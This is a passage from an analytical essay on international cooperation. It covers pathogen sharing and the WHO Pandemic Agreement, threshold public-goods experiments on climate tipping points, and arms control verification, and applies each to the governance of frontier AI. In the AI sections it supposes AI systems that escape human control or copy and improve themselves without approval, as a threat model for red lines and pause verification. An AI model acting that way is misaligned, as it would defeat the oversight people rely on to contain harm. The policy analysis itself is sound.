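Indonesia could have shared its samples of H5N1 bird flu, but its government refused because it wanted something in return. For decades, countries had given flu viruses free of charge to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates, and companies used them to develop vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them. In a pandemic, rich countries would have bought most of the supply, and Indonesia, which had more human cases than any other country, might have got little or none.

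Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the viruses belonged to the country where they were found. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave her argument some support, because it recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. It was also unclear whether Indonesia had broken the Health Regulations, which require governments to share "public health information" but do not mention samples in their list of what to send.

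Withholding the samples was dangerous, because scientists needed them to see whether the virus was adapting to humans. But it helped persuade the WHO's members to adopt a framework for pandemic influenza in 2011, under which companies that use the shared viruses promise vaccines, drugs or other benefits in return. Other countries were able to meet Indonesia's demands, but the agreement covered only influenza, and poorer countries learned from it that samples were among the few things they could bargain with.

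### The dispute over early COVID-19 reporting

On 31 December 2019 the health authority in Wuhan, China, posted a notice on its website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak from that notice, not through an official notification. It asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, a day late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but it first became public on 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai had it published without official approval. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency ten days later.

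China maintains that it informed the WHO promptly and openly. The US government blames both China and the WHO. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) accuses the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and of failing to show independence from its members' political influence.

The dates are stronger evidence that China was slow to report the outbreak than that the WHO could have done much about it. The WHO had to rely on what Chinese officials chose to tell it, and an international team investigating the origins of the virus reached Wuhan only in January 2021, with China's consent. If the WHO had criticised China openly, it might have received even less information. Many rich governments also failed, doing little for weeks after the WHO raised the alarm. *What if states don't listen?* quotes leaders in the United States, Brazil and India who dismissed the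 danger or declared victory over it.

The United States proposed a broad set of changes to the Health Regulations in January 2022, and the talks that followed drew more than 300 proposals. The changes adopted in June 2024 added a new highest level of alert and a committee to help states carry out the rules. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stricter body to check compliance. When the changes took effect in September 2025, eleven countries had rejected them. Seven of these needed their parliaments' approval first, but the United States, now under Donald Trump, objected mainly that the changes interfered with its sovereignty.

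### What the Pandemic Agreement would require

The WHO's members also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The text, as published by the WHO (2025), covers most of the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed, but it qualifies nearly every duty:

| Subject | What a party must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Carry out plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including safer laboratory work | "Subject to the availability of resources" |
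| Money | Keep up its own spending and help find funds for poorer countries | No fixed sum |
| Stockpiles | Avoid hoarding vaccines and drugs in a pandemic | "Should", not "shall" |
| Disputes | Negotiate | Arbitration only if both sides agree |
| Failure to comply | Report regularly and receive recommendations | "Non-punitive" |

The agreement's most serious weakness is that it sets no fixed sum. In the example of the ten countries, everything depends on someone paying to protect the tenth, but the agreement lets each rich country decide how much it can spare. The laboratory rules also depend on trust because, like the treaty that bans biological weapons, they provide for no outside inspection.

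The firmest obligation falls on companies. Participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO, under which each would aim to offer it 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it makes during a pandemic, as it makes them. At least half of that share would be donated, and the rest would be offered at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to need.

Under Article 22, nothing in the pandemic agreement gives the WHO authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, including by ordering it to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The clause was a response to widespread fear that the treaty would grant the WHO these powers. The WHO had never had them, so it lost nothing, but the clause confirmed that a government could still refuse to act in the next pandemic. A party can also leave the agreement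 with a year's notice once it has belonged for two years.

### The missing annex

No country has yet joined the agreement, because governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. In that annex, they must settle the dispute that Indonesia began, this time for every pathogen that might cause a pandemic. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

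Much of the difficulty comes from genetic data. A company no longer needs a physical sample to start work on a vaccine, because it can download the virus's genetic sequence. If anyone can download the sequence freely, scientists everywhere can start at once, but a company has little reason to sign a contract that obliges it to give vaccines away. If users must register and accept conditions first, poorer countries have a better chance of getting something in return, but research may slow when a delay of even a few days matters. The agreement calls for both open access and traceability, and leaves the question of how to reconcile them to the annex.

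African countries have proposed a "federated model" in which countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and manufacturers would have to accept terms of access and sign a contract with the WHO before using the samples or data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan, speaking for its region, argued that governments will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of countries that want fairer access, said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic. On the other side, the EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

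Both sides have good reasons for caution. If a poor country shares its samples first, rich countries may buy all the vaccine, as they largely did in 2021. A company that promises a fifth of its output may be unable to deliver it if its own government bans exports. The agreement therefore requires every part of the system to start at the same time, so that neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow.

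Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. The talks continued in September while health workers were fighting an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Patnaik, *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. The ninth round ended on 13 November with reports of significant progress but no agreement. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and negotiators aim to finish by May 2027 (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

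### The American departure

The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the agreement, and on 22 January 2026 it left the WHO. It had provided about a fifth of the organisation's operating budget. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the unpaid US dues at $278 million, and the WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays. The State Department refused to pay, saying the WHO had already cost American taxpayers too much.

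Leaving the WHO differs from leaving the Paris Agreement because the United States loses protection as well as avoiding costs. It no longer takes part in the global network that tracks influenza and supplies the virus samples for each year's vaccines. It also has less say in how the WHO helps the countries where the next outbreak is most likely to start.

The American government could still pay directly for better surveillance in those countries, and in the ten-country example it makes no difference who pays. But under its new health strategy, the government does not seem to choose countries only by how much they need protection. The charity Doctors Without Borders says American officials have openly made health aid conditional on mining deals. A country with a weak health system and no valuable minerals might get nothing, and everyone would remain exposed to any outbreak that spreads from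 it.

### The comparison with frontier AI

One careless developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, might endanger every country, as an outbreak can. A government that learns of a serious accident at home may also have reasons to hide it. But a new disease can appear almost anywhere, while only a few states, above all the United States and China, have the chips, money and expertise to build the most powerful models. That leaves fewer governments to persuade, but they are the hardest to influence. They can already afford to be careful, so aid will not help if they choose not to be, and no other country is strong enough to force them. If the cost of building dangerous models falls, more states will have to be careful, and some of them will need help.

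## When fear of a catastrophe is enough to make states cooperate

It is hard to pay or force a great power to be careful, but it may choose to be careful if it is sure that going too far would ruin it. In the climate models described earlier, slightly less effort does only slightly more harm, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Some dangers may instead have a threshold beyond which the damage is sudden and very large. An ice sheet may begin to collapse at a certain temperature, and a fish stock may crash once it falls below a certain size. If governments know where the threshold is, the temptation to free ride can disappear.

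### Why a known threshold works

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) set out the theory, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) turned it into a game played for money. Ten players each have €11 and can buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and stand for ordinary cuts in emissions. The other ten cost €1 each and stand for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it. If the pool ends up with fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15.

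Without the €15 loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer, so nobody buys any, although each player would gain €4 if everyone bought all ten.

The threshold turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each. A tenth who does the same spends €6 and finishes with €12.50. Buying 14 would save €1 but cost more than €15, and buying none would leave the player with €2.75. Every player is in the same position, so the group can stay at the threshold of 150 without enforcement. But if nobody else is buying, the 20 chips one player can buy won't reach 150, so it is better to buy none. Everyone then loses €4, which a separate fund of €20 per player covers.

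A player who stops contributing saves €5.25 after counting the lost returns, so a smaller loss would not keep players contributing even if they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not reduce contributions as long as the average loss is well above €5.25. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, for example, players have the same reason to contribute as before.

### Why an unknown threshold fails

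Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who pays €0.95 for the chip after getting €0.05 back, so no player gains by buying one. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200. Without expensive chips, the pool cannot exceed 100, the bottom of the range. Buying cheap chips then doesn't reduce the risk either, and the players face a prisoner's dilemma again.

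In general, let *X* be the loss, *c*<sub>B</sub> the price of an expensive chip, *b* its return to the buyer, and *W* the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. One more chip lowers the risk by 1/*W*, which is worth *X*/*W* to the buyer. Complete safety is therefore an equilibrium only if *X* ≥ (*c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*)*W*. If *X* = 15, *c*<sub>B</sub> = 1 and *b* = 0.05, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide.

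This dividing line depends on the stakes and the costs. A loss of €95 would be enough to keep the players safe with a range of 100 chips. Halving the price of the expensive chips would move the line from 15.8 to 33.3. In *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023) argue that the risk of social collapse and the falling cost of renewable energy mean the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes climate policy. The formula supports part of this, since cheaper technology lets fear sustain cooperation under greater uncertainty. But the expensive step in the model is removing carbon from the air, which has not become cheap the way solar panels have.

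### What players did

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change. After five practice rounds, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding, and then decided how many chips to buy. At the end, a spinning wheel on the screen settled anything uncertain.

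When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of the dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They added 300 new students to 200 from the first experiment, which gave ten groups for each range. An expensive chip again cost its buyer €0.95 after the return.

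| Threshold | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

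Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. When the number of chips needed to avert catastrophe could be anywhere from 140 to 160, even the best group bought only 139, so catastrophe was certain for every group. When the range was 145 to 155, success was only partial, because six groups left themselves a 20 to 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the risk took 155 chips, which ten players cannot divide equally, so some had to agree to buy more than others.

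The theory overestimated how far cooperation would fall. It predicted that players beyond the dividing line would buy no chips, but they bought 77 on average even with the widest range. Many bought only their ten cheap chips.

Pledges rose slightly as the range widened, while purchases fell by half. Players who knew the threshold used pledges to tell each other what they would do, while those who didn't know it mostly used pledges to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks, and the gap between goals and pledges has continued under the Paris Agreement. They cite research that puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. According to their model, governments could agree that 350 was the safest limit and still let the level rise past 550.

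### Whether a warning can come in time

Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a threshold approaches. Some natural systems, for example, recover more slowly from small shocks before they tip. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a warning. They recruited 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account was below the threshold at the end, each player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

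When groups knew that the threshold was $120, their average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 percent. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their chance was 42 percent. Other groups started with the same wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, leaving those groups with a 38 percent chance. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent. This more precise warning clearly increased contributions, but with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could have been luck.

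Uncertainty did less damage here than in Magdeburg, perhaps because players could watch each other contribute for ten rounds. It still did damage, as it generally did in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Even after the precise warning, only two of ten groups paid the $132 needed for complete safety. Most aimed for about $120, which left an even chance of disaster, although full safety would have cost each player only $2 more.

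A warning might also show that the danger is closer than anyone thought. A second paper by Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), tested the effect of such warnings on 750 people recruited online, in groups of five. The game was much the same, and each player had 40 tokens. The figures below are the share of groups whose payments reached 100 tokens, the middle of the earlier range, or 150 tokens, the middle of the later range.

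| What groups knew about the threshold | Reached 100 | Reached 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | – |
| Between 50 and 150 | 80% | – |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| Between 100 and 200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then a warning of 135 to 165 | About 90% | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then a warning of 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

In the easier condition, where the threshold averaged 100 tokens, uncertainty did not lower contributions, unlike in the earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in previous games of this kind. But uncertainty made the same contribution less likely to be enough. A group that contributed exactly 100 tokens was safe if the threshold was known to be 100, but had only about an even chance if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The 80 percent success rate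 is therefore the share of groups that reached at least even odds.

Knowing the exact target helped less when the target was expensive to reach. Players had to give up three-quarters of their money on average to reach 150, and more than a third of groups failed despite knowing the target.

The warnings led groups to pay more, but few reached the new target, partly because they had too little time. Five players could pay in at most 100 tokens over the last five rounds, so a group with 60 in the account halfway through needed 90 of those 100 to reach 150. A government that waits for a clear warning may also have too little time left to make the cuts it now wants.

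### How far players stand for governments

Most experiments of this kind use students. The 2026 participants were about 40 on average, and they still did worse under uncertainty when the threshold was high, so youth alone does not explain the results. Officials may also behave much like other people. According to Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Kertzer examined parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Hughes and Victor think that experienced leaders are more likely to decide rationally. If they are right, governments may do better than students when the threshold is known and worse when it is not, because rational players in Magdeburg would have bought nothing beyond the dividing line.

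A bigger difference is that governments act for other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) compared groups of six people playing for themselves with groups of six representatives, each playing for a "country" of three. All of them knew the threshold. In the first game, nine of the 15 groups playing for themselves reached it, but only five of the 15 groups of representatives did, although the representatives had been chosen at random. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less. Groups did better in later games, partly because the more generous players made up for the selfish ones.

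Fear of crossing a known threshold can lead countries to contribute without settling how much each contributes. A country that keeps contributing too little may get away with it, because the others would rather cover its share than suffer the catastrophe.

People whose living depends on a shared resource may also behave differently. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers play a fishing game in groups of four. A climate event might slow the growth of any stock below 28 fish. The fishers took less when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know how likely the event was. This is consistent with the Magdeburg results, because the fishers always knew where the threshold would be and were uncertain only about whether the event would come.

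Every player in a group saw the same range and faced the same kind of loss within about an hour, and none of the games included a government that doubts the evidence. Real governments disagree about the range, expect unequal damage, and may be out of office before the damage occurs. The experiments are good evidence that changing the incentives changes behaviour, but their success rates do not predict what states will do.

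### Where the danger from AI begins

Nobody knows at what level of AI capability the danger of catastrophe begins, or whether there is a single level. There is also no agreed scale, like those for temperature, for measuring how close AI is to such a level. If governments knew that any system above a certain level would escape human control and ruin its owner along with everyone else, they would need little trust in each other to cooperate. Even a state that expected its rival to cross that line would gain nothing by crossing it too.

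Greater uncertainty about where the danger begins can make a country more willing to go ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new level of capability is worth 10 to the country that reaches it first, and that the country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 50 levels, the first step carries a 2 percent risk and an average loss of 20, so the country holds back. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 200 levels, the risk is 0.5 percent and the average loss is only 5, so the country goes ahead.

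Each level the country passes safely leaves fewer levels at which the danger could begin, so the next step is riskier. After 100 levels, the average loss from another step reaches 10 and the country has no more reason to continue. By then it will have taken a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, although each step was small and seemed sensible. If its gains come at a rival's expense, the two countries together will have gained nothing by taking that risk.

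The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss were 10,000, the country would hold back even with 200 possible levels. Human extinction would outweigh any military or economic gain by far more than €15 outweighed a chip, so the failures in Magdeburg do not prove that fear of catastrophe cannot make states cooperate on AI. But as in the race models, a government will hold back out of fear only if it believes in the danger and dreads it more than defeat.

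Players in the experiments at least knew the odds, but governments do not know them for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies that disagree about how much this matters. Some found that groups do worse when they do not know how likely each possible threshold is, while others found no significant effect.

### Red lines and warning incidents

Governments can respond by choosing a limit themselves. Proposed red lines for AI include a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. A red line gives states something definite to coordinate on, and it can be easier to check than a general promise to be careful. But drawing a line does not make the danger begin there, so a government that thinks it can go slightly further at little risk still has a reason to do so.

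The Magdeburg players had this problem when the threshold was between 140 and 160. They easily found the safe line, since 69 percent proposed exactly 160 chips and 64 percent pledged 16. But only a third bought 16, and every group failed. An agreed red line for AI would probably need further support, such as strong evidence that the danger begins close to the line, or a penalty like trade restrictions to replace fear.

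A serious accident could supply some of that evidence. If an AI system escaped control and did limited damage before people stopped it, officials who had dismissed the danger might change their minds and expect a larger loss from a catastrophe. In the model, states that expect a larger loss can maintain restraint under more uncertainty. But an accident might reveal little about where the point of no return lies, and in the experiments vague warnings helped much less than precise ones. Some governments might also conclude that AI accidents are survivable, or see a rival's accident as a chance to get ahead.

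Timing could be a bigger problem for AI than for climate change, because AI capabilities can advance a long way while governments are still arguing about what an accident meant. The 2026 experiment suggests one way to prepare. Players' initial pledges were a poor guide to what they would eventually pay, but the pledges they made halfway through were much better. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend requiring governments to make new pledges after a precise climate warning. States could agree on a similar rule for AI before any accident happens, including which projects they would pause while they negotiated.

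## How states check that a rival is keeping its word

A pledge to pause an AI project is of little use to a rival that cannot tell whether the project has stopped. Any promise of restraint has this problem, so parties to an agreement need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it. But an inspector who looks closely enough to confirm that a country has no forbidden weapons usually learns other things too, and some governments would rather have no agreement than let a rival learn them.

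### Too little openness or too much

Arms races leave both rivals poorer and little safer. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces, and in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to spend less. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere without harming the country they inspect, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspecting state would see any violation at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal.

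Inspections can make the inspected state less secure, because someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal therefore needs monitoring that is close enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Inspections that deter one country from cheating can also tempt the other to break the deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Country B promises not to arm, and country A inspects. B gets 10 by complying, 20 by cheating undetected and 0 if A catches it. If the chance of detection is *t*, cheating is worth 20(1 − *t*) on average, so B complies if *t* is at least 50 percent. A gets 10 by keeping the deal. By attacking or rearming, it gets 4 plus a bonus of 8*t* for what its inspectors have learned, so it keeps the deal if *t* is at most 75 percent.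 Both countries therefore keep the deal when *t* is between 50 and 75 percent. But if the same sites hold B's other military secrets and the bonus is 16*t*, A keeps the deal only if *t* is at most 37.5 percent, and no level of inspection keeps both countries in the deal.

The conflict is worse when the forbidden item is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to see more. It is also worse in a secretive country, where inspectors are more likely to come across something the government wants to hide.

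### Promises that a stronger state would break

B could ask A to promise not to exploit what A's inspectors learn. But A may later want to break that promise, and no authority can make A keep it. Scholars call this a commitment problem, and it is most dangerous when the balance of power is shifting.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a region that yields 100 a year. A war would settle the dispute for good, but each would lose 10 a year from the damage. Today each has an even chance of winning and can expect 40 a year from fighting, so both would prefer to split the region and take 50. But B is arming, and from next year it would have a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 80 a year from fighting and would accept no less, leaving A with at most 20. Even if B gave up the whole 100 this year, A would get at most 280 over ten years, compared with 400 from fighting now. Once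 B is strong, it has no reason to settle for 50, so A may attack now, although both know that an even split every year would leave them better off than war.

Inspections can solve this problem when the shift in power comes from weapons that inspectors would see, because A can then stop worrying that power will shift next year. But if the inspections make B easier to defeat, they shift power towards A, and B has to rely on A's restraint instead. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why states refuse inspections that would otherwise save both sides the cost of an arms race.

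### What rivals have agreed to show

Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing UN inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal weapons work. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. That goes too far, since it assumes that American leaders wanted only to disarm Saddam, but the case does show that a government can have good reason to obstruct inspectors even when it has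 stopped its weapons programmes.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies and newspapers could count them. The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have told the difference. The British government did not want inspectors to discover how small its stocks of war material were, because the French might then have stopped believing its promise to defend them against a German attack.

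During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear delivery systems in 1964 but reached the first strategic arms limits in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to track. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret American work. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

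The change came partly from better equipment and partly from Soviet leaders deciding that their generals were hiding incompetence more than strength. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book examines this kind of politics and argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, because other obstacles were present in each setting. The evidence is most convincing where the same rivals first failed to agree and later succeeded, because the main change was in how much they could see of each other's forces or had to reveal of their own.

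### New START and what followed it

New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, relied on the same principle of showing one thing and hiding the rest. From 2018 each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two countries exchanged lists of where each missile and bomber was, gave each one an identifying mark and told each other when they moved them. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

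Each side could also make 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

New START counted only what the United States and Russia could check without exposing too much. A bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more, and warheads in storage did not count. Within those limits, the system worked for about nine years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

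No binding agreement has replaced New START. Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year, though "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The American government wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones in which Russia has a large lead, and that addresses China's growing arsenal. China answered that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage".

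On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds no steps towards limits in their statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts, a change that may matter later.

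The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines from space, but they can no longer confirm how many warheads are on a missile. Either country could add warheads fairly quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators in February that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

### A ban without inspectors

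The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined but kept up a secret programme. According to Cross and Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. American intelligence grossly underestimated it, which a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the country's worst intelligence failure of the Cold War. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

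To repair the omission, members began negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. In the American view, the draft therefore met neither of the two requirements in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The talks collapsed that year.

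Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have made little recent progress on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to look again at compliance and verification, and gave it until the next review conference, due by 2027. Two years later the group failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and technical help. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

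Missiles are far easier to count than germs, so inspections alone may not explain the difference between New START and the biological convention. Research on a biological weapon looks much like research on a vaccine, and most biological weapons programmes have had fewer than a hundred staff. Inspectors might have missed programmes that small, but one the size of the Soviet programme would have been much harder to hide.

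The number of countries with offensive programmes does seem to have fallen under the convention. It peaked at ten in the late 1970s, even though the treaty had come into force in 1975. In April 2025 the US government said that two countries, Russia and North Korea, had such programmes, and raised lesser concerns about Iran and China. Cross and Carus attribute the decline mostly to armies finding the weapons of little use. A ban can work without inspectors when few members want what it forbids, but this doesn't apply to frontier AI, which governments and companies want very much.

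### A pause that gets harder to guard

Training the most capable AI models takes many chips, which inspectors can count. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on this. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, stop advancing AI in 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only at audited sites.

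Gan asks how long such a pause could hold. The danger is a secret advance, meaning progress that one country makes in breach of the agreement and hides from the other. A country's response window is the time it has to act on a secret advance before it suffers the consequences.

In his model, a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing. If the follower gains *a* each month from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* by picking up the leader's ideas, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of borrowed progress to its own at the start. The follower borrows less as the gap closes, so its progress slows. If about four-fifths of its early progress is borrowed, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

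During the pause neither country improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that the number of chips doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that number. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has 16 times as many chips as one that starts on the first day, and its research runs four times as fast. The visible gap between the countries is the same, but the response window shrinks from 12 months to 5.74.

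Whether a shorter window ends the agreement depends on what monitoring costs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other fails to respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time faces a race and gets 1, so cheating stops paying off once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. If inspectors would detect a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the rate of detection needed.

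Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*, while pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time inspectors may take to find a breach (months) | Cost of monitoring to each country | Is it worth 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
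| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring is still possible, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
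| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| A country needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader | Fails from the start |

Joint safety research makes the pause more valuable, so both countries will give up more to protect it. A pause is hardest for closely matched rivals, because a follower with plenty of chips needs few of its rival's ideas and catches up in 4.4 months.

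In the usual commitment problem, a country builds up its army and its neighbours can see the military balance shift. Here the balance looks steady, but either side could upset it more and more quickly.

### How far to trust the dates

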